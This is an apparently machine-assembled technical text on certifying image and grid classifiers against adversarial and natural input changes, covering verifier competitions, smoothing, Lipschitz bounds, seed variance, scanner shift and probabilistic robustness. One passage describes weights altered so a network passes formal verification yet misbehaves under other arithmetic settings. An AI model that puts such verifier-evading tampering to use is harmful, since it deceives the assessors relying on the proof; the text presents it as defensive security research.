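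The winner solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances (95%), but 1,080 of those involved two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights. All 124 instances it failed to solve came from image benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, where the networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, it solved 64.5%. The designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could settle, so this figure is not a certified accuracy.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for a network with 138 million weights, though some of those instances allowed only a single pixel to change. It solved only 125 of 200 instances for two vision transformers with under 80,000 weights each, but there every pixel could change and the benchmark had left out the easy images.

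Current tools can verify small control networks. The ACAS Xu benchmark uses networks with 300 neurons and five inputs that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. Verifying their properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 verifiers and 3,373 regular instances. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%.

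A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple solved 46%. It uses projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. So most of the counterexamples were easy to find, but most of the proofs needed more than simple bounds.

The organisers also ruled that a counterexample that misses an output limit by no more than 0.0001 still earns points but can no longer overturn another verifier's proof. This stops a rounding difference from discrediting a valid proof, but it may also let a false proof stand. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong or unsupported answers in 2026, and even α,β-CROWN had one. An assessor should check an important proof with a different verifier.

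Timeouts can also make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These two are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
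| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network may be more robust than the standard one, although it looks less robust. If every image that timed out is robust, its robust accuracy is 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The timeouts on the wider network alone took more than 16 days of computing.

### Choosing between noise, Lipschitz bounds and verification

| | Random noise | Lipschitz bound | Verification |
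|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Usually L2, with a small chance of error for each input | Usually L2, with no chance of sampling error | Usually L∞ or a separate range for each input; may end in "unknown" |
| Networks it suits | Any, if they stay accurate under noise | Only those built for it | Trained networks, preferably ones trained to be verifiable |
| Cost per input | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 runs; 6 to 110 seconds in the ImageNet examples above | One run | From seconds to more than 1,000 seconds |
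| Model size | No limit in principle | Up to 2 billion weights so far | A few million weights if the whole image can change, and often fewer |

The guarantees cover different attackers, but they can be roughly compared on CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 2/255 gives an L2 norm of 111/255. LipNeXt's certificate at an L2 radius of 108/255 therefore covers almost every change within an L∞ budget of 2/255. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images, compared with 66.04% for the standard-width network above, so verification does better against an attacker who alters every pixel slightly. But the L2 certificate also covers a change of 108 levels to a single value, which the L∞ certificate does not. Smoothing certified 57% at a somewhat larger L2 radius of 0.5, so smoothing is only slightly ahead of LipNeXt on these small images.

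Verification is the natural choice for the grid assistant if its network is small. The attacker's 10% limit gives each reading its own range. A verifier can use those ranges exactly, while a single L2 radius would fit them badly. The operator needs a procedure for when the verifier returns "unknown", just as for abstentions under smoothing.

Verification is unlikely to work for an X-ray model, which has tens of thousands of inputs and is usually very large. A hospital that has to keep its existing network could try smoothing, probably with a denoiser in front. A hospital that can commission a new network could choose a Lipschitz design, which gives a certified radius with every prediction for almost no extra computation. If the radius around the X-ray the network receives is larger than the biggest change the attacker could have made, the unaltered X-ray also lies within that radius and would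 have been given the same label.

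## Checking what a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves only that one network gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of one particular input. A buyer can easily mistake it for a promise that the system is safe from attack. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, worry that certificates may at present provide more security theatre than security, because an operator who trusts a "guarantee" may drop other precautions. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certificates as a minimum requirement for safety-critical models and as a way to end the cycle in which better attacks defeat each new defence. The two views are compatible, because the first is mostly a complaint about how people read certificates. An assessor therefore has to know what each certificate omits.

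### A stable answer can be wrong

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, whether or not the current label is right. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same class 75% of the time. Randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5 would certify a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.34, around every possible X-ray. If that class were "normal" and 95% of patients were healthy, certified accuracy at that radius would be 95%, even though the smoothed model would miss every sick patient.

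If an attacker alters an X-ray enough to push it well past the decision boundary, the procedure certifies the wrong label as readily as it would the right one. A certificate is therefore no evidence that an input is genuine. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers who can see the certified radius can use it to rule out places to search, so only trusted users should see it.

Mangal and colleagues have a good reply for attackers who stay within the budget. A large enough certified radius around the X-ray the model receives shows that the attacker has not changed the model's answer, even if the model was also wrong about the unaltered X-ray. Their proof that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack assumes that inputs with different correct labels are at least twice the budget apart and that no permitted change alters the correct label.

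Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that changes within a certified limit can alter an image's correct label. They examined a model for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a certified accuracy of 87% for L∞ changes up to 0.4. Within that limit, they altered digits until people read them as different digits, succeeding on 37% of images with an automated method and 88% by hand. The model mostly kept its original answers, as certified, so it agreed with people on only 60% of the automated images and 12% of the handmade ones. The latter is about the rate expected from guessing.

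A limit of 0.4 is 40% of the brightness range and about fifty times the 2/255 used in many certificates for photographs, so this failure is much less likely at small limits. It is harder to avoid on a power grid. Suppose a line can carry 100 MW, its reading is 96 MW and the assistant recommends no action. A certificate for changes of up to 10% means it would still recommend no action at 105 MW. That is right if an attacker has inflated the reading but wrong if the load has really risen. The assistant receives the same numbers in both cases, so no certificate can ensure the right response to both. The operator has to certify against smaller changes when the line is near capacity or keep a separate overload alarm.

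### One norm and one radius

The mismatch between norms is wider for a colour image than for a greyscale X-ray. At 224 × 224 pixels, a colour image has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the change has an L∞ norm of 0.0314 and an L2 norm of 388 × 0.0314, or about 12.2. An L2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers all changes only up to an L∞ norm of 0.5/388, or about 0.33/255, which is a third of one brightness level and about 1/24 of the attacker's 8/255.

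Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. A certificate of radius r in the Lp norm rules out every attack measured in the Lq norm only up to

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

For an L2 certificate and an L∞ attack, p is 2 and 1/q is 0, so the factor is 1/√d. For an L∞ certificate and an L2 attack, the factor is 1. An L∞ certificate of 8/255 therefore guarantees robustness to all L2 changes only up to a size of 0.031, because an L2 attacker can put the whole change into a single input value.

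A larger L2 radius would not solve the problem in practice. Covering every L∞ change of up to 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 12.2. Smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. A buyer concerned about slight changes to every pixel should ask for a certificate computed in L∞.

The radius also means little, as Cullen and colleagues point out, until someone measures how far apart ordinary inputs are. A radius of 2 might contain every other input in the dataset or none of them. Some changes that people barely notice are large in every norm. Shifting an X-ray sideways by a few pixels changes the values along every edge in the image, so a certificate for small changes in pixel values is unlikely to cover the shift.

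Mangal and colleagues answer that researchers can describe a rotation by its angle and certify a range of angles instead. They doubt that anyone can define "looks the same to a person" precisely enough for a proof. If a second model judged similarity, an attacker could fool both at once. This is a fair defence of norms as a research tool, but an attacker can still choose a change that nobody has certified.

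### After the inputs have changed

Experiments on corrupted images show that certified accuracy can fall when the inputs change. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) tests models on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as blur and fog at five levels of severity. For a smoothed model trained on images with Gaussian noise, the share of correct predictions fell from 68.6% at the mildest level to 59.6% at the most severe, and the average certified radius fell from 0.392 to 0.298. Models trained with four other methods lost 7.5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy over the same range. Some types of corruption can cause larger losses than these averages show. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) finds a drastic decline under low-frequency corruptions, which vary gradually across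 an image.

A hospital that certifies every X-ray as it arrives still has to measure accuracy on its new patients. Mangal and colleagues suggest that a system could reject any input it cannot certify or send it to a person. This keeps the guarantee of stability up to date and needs no correct labels, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are right. In the CIFAR-10-C results, the certificates were computed afresh on the corrupted images, and the model was still wrong more often.

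*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) goes further by certifying the accuracy itself. It limits how far the whole distribution may shift, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The paper tests changes in colour, hue, brightness and saturation. For small shifts, the certified accuracy stays reasonably close to the measured accuracy of a model trained for such changes. The assessor has to specify the kind of shift and its maximum size in advance, which is realistic for a scanner's brightness setting but much less so for a new disease.

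### The network that runs is not quite the network in the proof

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but the network in a hospital runs on a computer that rounds. Because of this rounding, the network's output can depend on the order of the additions. A machine that keeps three digits computes (1,000 + 4) − 1,000 as 0, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, but it computes (1,000 − 1,000) + 4 as 4. Real processors keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers. The order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images handled at once, and it can vary from run to run.

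In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, where they contain every output the deployed network could produce. Interval bounds achieve theoretical soundness by rounding each lower limit down and each upper limit up, but they are computed using one order of additions. Szász and colleagues prove that another order can give a result outside those bounds. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds. Checking only the worst order would be enough, but they suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

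They then tested the argument with altered versions of a digit classifier whose harmful behaviour appears only in some computing environments. One version was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when the same processor handled one. They ran eight verifiers on 100 images for each of four versions. A practically sound verifier would not have certified any of them.

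| Verifiers | Behaviour depends on number precision | Depends on order, easy to detect | Depends on order, harder | Depends on order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Detected | Detected | Missed |

β-CROWN missed the same three versions in every configuration, on ordinary and graphics processors. Szász and colleagues regard the four successes in the "harder" column as lucky accidents, because nothing in those methods guarantees them. The last column is weaker evidence of practical danger, since none of the eight environments they tried triggered that version. But the first column is serious enough. A supplier could pass verification at one precision and deliver a model that misbehaves at another.

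These attacks require control of the network's weights. Rounding can still produce false certificates for an honestly trained network, but they are harder to find. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adjusted the brightness of images until a complete verifier could only just certify them. They then found altered versions within the budget that the network misclassified when run, although the verifier had ruled out such errors. Rounding errors differed between implementations of the same network, so each needed its own search.

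Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for certificates made false by rounding errors. He found none among the test images of three honestly trained models at the radii normally used for them. The false certificates he found for specially chosen images had radii of about two millionths or less. He then altered model weights to enlarge the rounding errors. The altered MNIST model was still 98.33% accurate, and a formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of its 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 model, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. Rounding is therefore a much smaller risk for a hospital that trains its own model than for one that accepts a model from an unknown source.

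Murray's certifier guards against rounding error by requiring the gap between the top two scores to exceed the usual Lipschitz allowance plus a bound on the rounding error anywhere within the radius. It rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false. With 32-bit numbers, this stricter test lowered certified accuracy by between 0.2 and 3.6 points on five of six models. On the sixth, a CIFAR-10 model, certified accuracy fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measurements from a more precise run of the network brought it back to 27.52%. With 64-bit numbers, the test did not lower certified accuracy. With 16-bit numbers, the method could not certify any input, so an operator who converts a model to 16 bits to save memory could not use it.

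Fixed-point arithmetic is another remedy. It stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so sums are the same in any order unless they grow too large for the format. Szász and colleagues mention it as a way to achieve practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks, which use a small set of values. An operator who keeps floating-point arithmetic can fix the hardware, software and order of operations, then use a verifier that follows exactly the same order and rounding. Any later software update would require a new proof.

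### Variation between training runs

Developers usually start training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on each of two datasets, varying only the seed. They stopped training when the networks reached nearly the same accuracy, then gave α,β-CROWN up to five minutes to certify each of 100 test images.

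| Dataset and L∞ budget | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks varied by only 0.057 points, so a buyer could not have used it to tell which ones were easy to certify. The second dataset contains pictures of the surface of Mars, with or without frost.

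Le and Cao compare these deviations with the gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gave a confidence interval. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and they conclude that such results are probably unconvincing. That conclusion is too strong, because their networks had ordinary training, while the papers develop methods that make networks robust or easier to certify, and those networks may vary much less. The chosen budgets also lie where the certified share drops steeply, from 82% to 22% on MNIST, so a slight difference between networks has a large effect. Still, the lack of confidence intervals is a weakness in all eleven papers.

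Choosing the best seed may not help. Le and Cao split each set of 100 images in half and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars pictures. With only 50 images in each half, chance could account for much of the difference between the Mars networks. A developer who picks the best of ten networks should therefore measure its certified accuracy again on images not used to choose it. One network's certificates also don't apply to another, so a hospital needs a new measurement each time the supplier retrains the model, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

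### Conditions that nobody stated

A proof about a neural network supports a claim about a hospital or power grid only if certain conditions hold outside the network. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, reviewed 104 papers about cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions and sorted the assumptions by subject. Of the labels they assigned, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model of the system and only 8.5% sensing and perception, even though a controller can respond only to what its sensors report. Explicit conditions on neural networks were also rare.

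The sorting may explain some of this imbalance, since the reviewers note that papers sometimes include perception and timing within a larger abstract model. The reviewers also selected the papers themselves and left out work on security. The review measures what researchers write down, so it is not evidence that the unstated conditions usually fail, although operators cannot check conditions that nobody has stated.

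One of the reviewed papers states such a condition precisely. Its safety guarantee holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing, which a grid operator could check against the communication log. Another condition in the review is "no distribution shift", meaning that data in operation follow the same distribution as the calibration data. For the grid assistant, a certificate for changes of up to 10% also assumes that no failed sensor reports zero and that no reading arrives from an earlier five-minute cycle. Either fault could move the input far outside the certified range without any attacker.

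### Certifying a failure rate instead

Some methods bound how often failures occur instead of giving a guarantee for each input. In *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), the regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes that the system must withstand. The developer then estimates the failure rate over that range, without needing the network's weights.

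Their procedure uses existing tools called RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes random changes to one input and records the highest score that any wrong class receives each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard transformation, it calculates the chance that a wrong class passes a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs from one class, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of that average. For an error of at most t, except with probability α, the number of independent inputs needed is

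n = ln(1/α) / (2t²).

With t = 1% and α = 1%, the procedure needs about 23,000 inputs. Levy and Perl's example is an emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, borrowed from aviation. Setting t = 10⁻⁹ raises the number of inputs to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second. The limit is also per hour, while the procedure estimates failures per altered image. The example includes no measured failure rate, so it doesn't show that anyone could certify such a system this way.

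The method is more convincing for modest limits. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks in which RoMA took under 16 minutes to estimate the failure probability to within 1% of the exact value, while exact counting took hours. When language models were tested with random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution. This removes the formal guarantee, although the estimates in one check were accurate to 0.17 points.

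This approach uses random input changes, so it suits sensor noise and dirty lenses but does not cover the worst case. Levy and Perl make no claim about deliberate attacks or inputs outside the declared range.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the compute-heavy part of randomised smoothing with a faster test, which they calibrate on unlabelled inputs. The guarantee still covers attacks, but as an average over future inputs. It limits how often the test approves a prediction that an attacker has changed to a chosen rate. Unlike the surrogate network in RRISE, the calibration accounts for altered inputs within the radius.

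On ImageNet, with an L2 radius of 0.14 and a permitted rate of 5%, the results were as follows:

| Method | Share of images certified | Runs of the network per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.11% | 51 |
| Cheap test first, smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 829 |

As with RRISE, the guarantee holds only on average, and a shift can invalidate it. The permitted errors could all fall on one group of patients, or they could all fall on the approved images and make up 9% of the cheap test's approvals. The guarantee also does not protect a patient whom an attacker has singled out.

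### Questions for anyone presenting a certificate

- Does the guarantee hold for every certified input, or only on average? If there is a chance of error, how large is it, and is it per input or over all inputs?
- In which norm and at what radius does it hold, and could the attacker in the threat model go beyond either? A figure converted from another norm is usually a poor substitute for one computed directly.
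- How far apart are ordinary inputs with different correct answers, measured in the same norm?
- What is the certified accuracy for each diagnosis or grid condition, on how many inputs, and when did somebody collect them?
- Does the live system certify each input as it arrives? Who deals with the ones it cannot certify, and how quickly?
- Which model file, number format, processor, software version and batch size does the proof cover, and will the same ones run in service?
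- Who trained the weights? If it was an outside party, does the proof allow for rounding?
- How many networks did the developer train before choosing this one, and did anyone test the winner on fresh inputs?
- What does the guarantee assume about missing, late or faulty readings, and who checks those assumptions during operation?
- Which updates or changes in use would end the certificate, and who has the authority to take the system out of service when that happens?

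## Measuring how accuracy changes when the inputs change

A new scanner or an unusually cold winter can move a model's inputs far outside any certified radius. To measure the effect on accuracy, an assessor needs labelled data that differ from the training data in a similar way. An assessor can't use an ordinary test set for this, because developers usually draw it at random from the same hospitals, machines and months as the training data.

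### Holding out whole hospitals, devices and periods

A shift test holds out every record from one site, device or period. For an X-ray model this could be one hospital or one make of scanner, and for the grid assistant it could be the most recent winter. If the developers also want to compare models under shift and choose one, they need a second held-out group for that, or the final result will be too optimistic.

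Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets that are split in this way or into subgroups. One of them, Camelyon17, consists of small patches cut from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The model has to decide whether a patch contains tumour. Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on three hospitals, used a fourth to choose the settings, and tested it on the fifth, whose slides looked the most different. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds:

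| Where the test patches came from | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2% | 5.2 points |
| Fourth hospital | 84.9% | 3.1 points |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3% | 6.4 points |

Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. At the fifth hospital, the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the training and reported 96.6% accuracy at the training hospitals, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

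Accuracy at one held-out hospital is a poor predictor of accuracy at another, and testing on many patches does not help much. The fifth hospital supplied 85,054 patches, which would give a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points if they were independent. But they came from only ten slides, and changing only the training seed moved accuracy by far more than 0.3 points. A buyer receives one trained network, so the assessor should test that network rather than rely on the average of ten networks.

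Camelyon17 also mixes several causes. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of the hospitals share a type of scanner and the other two each use a different one. Moving to a new hospital can therefore change the scanner, the tissue staining and the patients at once. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) studied the scanner's effect on a model that finds dividing cells in breast tumours. The model's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was 0.683 when the training images came from the same scanner as the test images and 0.325 when they came from a single different one. A standard measure of the distance between two sets of images did not reflect these losses, so measuring how different the new images look cannot replace labelling some of them.

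### Separating the shift from harder cases

The fall from 93.2% to 70.3% may not all be due to the shift, because the fifth hospital's slides might be harder for any model. Ideally an assessor would keep the test images fixed and compare a model trained at the old sites with one trained on just as much data from the new site. Few hospitals have enough labels for that. Koh and colleagues instead moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

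The test images were the same in both cases, so their difficulty cannot explain the 11.9-point rise. With ten runs of each kind, the 95% interval for the rise is roughly 4 to 20 points. One slide is very little training data, so the full effect of the shift is probably larger.

The remaining gap between 82.9% and 93.2% is about ten points. Some of it may be due to shift that one slide could not correct, and some to harder slides. The 93.2% baseline is also inflated, because the test patches come from the same slides that the model trained on, so they share a patient, a stain and a scan with the training patches. A developer can avoid this by keeping all the images from one patient in either the training set or the test set.

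### Reporting the worst group

A model can be accurate on average but work badly for a particular group. In a WILDS dataset of online comments, a model that flags toxic comments was 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% accurate in its worst case across eight demographic groups mentioned in the comments. In another dataset, the task is to identify the type of building or land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. Accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% when the training data included some of the later images.

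Training methods that target such gaps have had mixed results. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, raised worst-group accuracy for comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. On Camelyon17 its accuracy was 68.4%, slightly below that of ordinary training.

The worst of many small groups will look bad partly by chance. If a model is 90% accurate for each of ten groups and the assessor tests 50 images from each, the lowest score will typically be around 83%. The report should give the number of images and a confidence interval for every group, and the assessor should retest the lowest-scoring group on new images.

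Koh and colleagues chose datasets that showed large drops and left out others that did not, so WILDS does not show how often a shift does harm. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) is more informative about that, reporting that a change of scanner lowered performance in 11 of 14 medical imaging settings. The losses were most severe for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT.

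### Synthetic corruptions and ImageNet-C

If no data from a second site exist, an assessor can damage the existing test images on purpose. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this to the ImageNet photographs. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. For each corruption they add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network:

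corruption error = (sum of the model's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates).

If a model's error rates add up to 200% and AlexNet's to 250%, the corruption error is 80%. The mean over all 15 corruptions was 76.7% for ResNet-50, a common network, which means it made about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that its error rate was 76.7%. Much of that gain came from higher accuracy in general. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's error on clean images before comparing the networks, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

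Newer models do much better, but a good score on corrupted images does not guarantee a good score on other unfamiliar ones. These figures from *DINOv3* (2025) are for three large pretrained image models, each with a simple classifier trained on top:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) | Accuracy on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 66.4% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 78.6% |
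| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 79.0% |

DINOv2 copes better with corruptions than SigLIP 2 but scores 12 points lower on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs. Koh and colleagues likewise warn that robustness to synthetic changes does not necessarily carry over to real ones. A corruption test is still useful to a hospital that knows which faults to expect, such as blur from a worn scanner, and can use its own rejected images to decide how severe the simulated faults should be.

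### What foundation models have changed

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. On Camelyon17, the best foundation models have closed most of the gap by at least one measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a random tumour patch gets a higher score than a random normal one. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained a simple classifier on top of each of eight foundation models, using labels from one hospital, and tested it at another, for all 20 ordered pairs of hospitals. The average AUROC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general image model, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model.

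An AUROC of 0.996 at the new hospital means that the model scores a random tumour patch above a random normal patch 99.6% of the time, which is different from classifying 99.6% of patches correctly. If a new scanner raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but many normal patches could cross the threshold for "tumour". *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment that digitised identical slides on different scanners. AUROC stayed largely stable, but how closely predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies depended on the scanner. An assessor should therefore also measure accuracy at the threshold that the hospital will use.

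Models not adapted to the task do much worse. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports accuracies of 62% for BiomedCLIP, 50% for PubMedCLIP and 43% for CLIP at a held-out Camelyon17 hospital.

Models that grade prostate cancer have transferred less well between hospitals than models that find tumour in a patch. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024) used slides from Radboud, a Dutch hospital, and Karolinska in Sweden. They measured how well the models' grades agreed with the recorded grades using weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With the foundation model UNI, kappa was 0.888 when the training and test data covered both sites, but 0.247 when they trained on Radboud slides and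 tested on Karolinska slides.

All eleven foundation models performed much worse in this test, and larger or newer ones were not reliably better. Adding more training slides from Radboud did not improve performance at Karolinska, but including a modest share of Karolinska slides brought it close to that of training on Karolinska slides alone. Part of the loss may come from differences in how the two hospitals' pathologists assign grades, which better image processing would not remove.

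Researchers are also trying to remove the scanner's influence directly. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the training loss that reduces differences between scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning* trains on matched images of the same tissue from several scanners and stains.

### Estimating new accuracy from old labels

A hospital may have plenty of new X-rays but no correct answers for them yet. Importance weighting estimates accuracy on the new images from old labelled ones. Let a(x) be the probability that the model is right about input x. Accuracy on new inputs is the sum of p_new(x) · a(x) over all inputs, which equals

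the sum of p_old(x) · w(x) · a(x), where w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x).

The assessor gives each old example the weight w(x), adds up the weights of those the model got right, and divides by the total number of old examples. The method relies on a(x) being the same in both periods, which is true under covariate shift because p(y|x) has not changed.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 old labelled X-rays, 800 from patients under 60 and 200 from older patients. The model is right about 760 of the younger patients (95%) and 160 of the older ones (80%), so its accuracy is 92%. The new patients are half younger and half older, and within each age group the X-rays are of the same kind as before. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. The estimate is

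(0.625 × 760 + 2.5 × 160) / 1,000 = 87.5%.

Weighting makes the accuracy estimate less precise. The effective number of examples is commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw², which is 640 here instead of 1,000. If 90% of the new patients were older, it would be only 246, because a few of the original X-rays would carry most of the weight.

The method fails when some new inputs have no counterpart in the old data. Suppose 30% of the new patients are children, whom the hospital had never treated, and the rest are split equally between the two adult groups. For children, p_old(x) is zero, so the weight is undefined. The old labels give an accuracy of 87.5% for the adults, but overall accuracy could be anywhere from 61% to 91%. The weights should average 1, so their average of 0.7 here is a warning sign. Many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which removes the warning and gives 87.5% for everyone.

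With images, the assessor usually has to estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If there are equal numbers of old and new images and the classifier gives an old image an 80% chance of being new, that image's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In Gustafsson and Rantalainen's study, the slides from the two hospitals formed clearly separate clusters in all twelve models they plotted. A classifier would probably distinguish the two sets almost perfectly and give nearly every old slide a weight close to zero. The accuracy estimate would then depend on at most a few unusual slides.

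Weighting also fails if p(y|x) has changed. Suppose a new guideline changes the correct answer for some older patients, and the model's accuracy for that group drops from 80% to 70%. True accuracy in the half-and-half population is now 82.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 87.5% because the old labels all follow the old guideline. Labelling 100 new X-rays from older patients would probably reveal the error. If the model got 70 right, the 95% interval would be 60% to 78%, which excludes the old accuracy of 80%.

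Koyun's results include extreme cases in which the new task defined a positive result differently and usually involved different tissue as well. AUROC then fell to about 0.5, the same as guessing. In one of these tests, a classifier trained to distinguish two kinds of polyp had to find tumour in lymph nodes. For most of the models, adding more polyp labels made the predicted probabilities for the lymph nodes less accurate.

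### The chance that an ordinary disturbance changes the answer

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model still gives the correct answer after a random disturbance of a stated kind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for an input x as

PR(x, γ) = probability that f(x + δ) = y,

where f is the model, y the correct answer, and δ a random change of size at most γ. Assessors estimate it by drawing many random changes and counting correct answers. One minus this number is the chance that the disturbance causes an error.

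Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, measured probabilistic robustness on PathMNIST, a MedMNIST dataset of bowel tissue images in nine classes. ResNet-18 was 90.68% accurate on the original test images. Its probabilistic robustness was 66% for poor focus, 40% for motion blur, and 63% or 77% for a change in brightness, depending on the direction. ResNet-50 was more accurate on the original images but hardly more robust to motion blur, at 41%.

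The study compares these figures with accuracy on the original images, but it follows the PRBench protocol, which counts only images that the model first classified correctly. For motion blur, 40% of the 90.68% first classified correctly is about 36% of all images, so the loss in accuracy is greater than it looks. The results cover one dataset and two networks, and they depend on how strong the blur is.

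How often the disturbance occurs matters just as much. If one image in 100 had motion blur of this strength and the rest were normal, overall accuracy would fall only from 90.7% to 90.1%. A hospital should therefore report the robustness to each disturbance together with its frequency, because the small drop in overall accuracy would not show that most blurred images are misclassified.

An average can hide images that nearly always fail, so *PRBench* also reports the share of images that keep their label at least a chosen percentage of the time. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with random noise of up to 0.03, the average was 97.64%, but only 89.82% of correctly classified images kept their label at least 99% of the time.

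### Does resistance to attack help with natural change?

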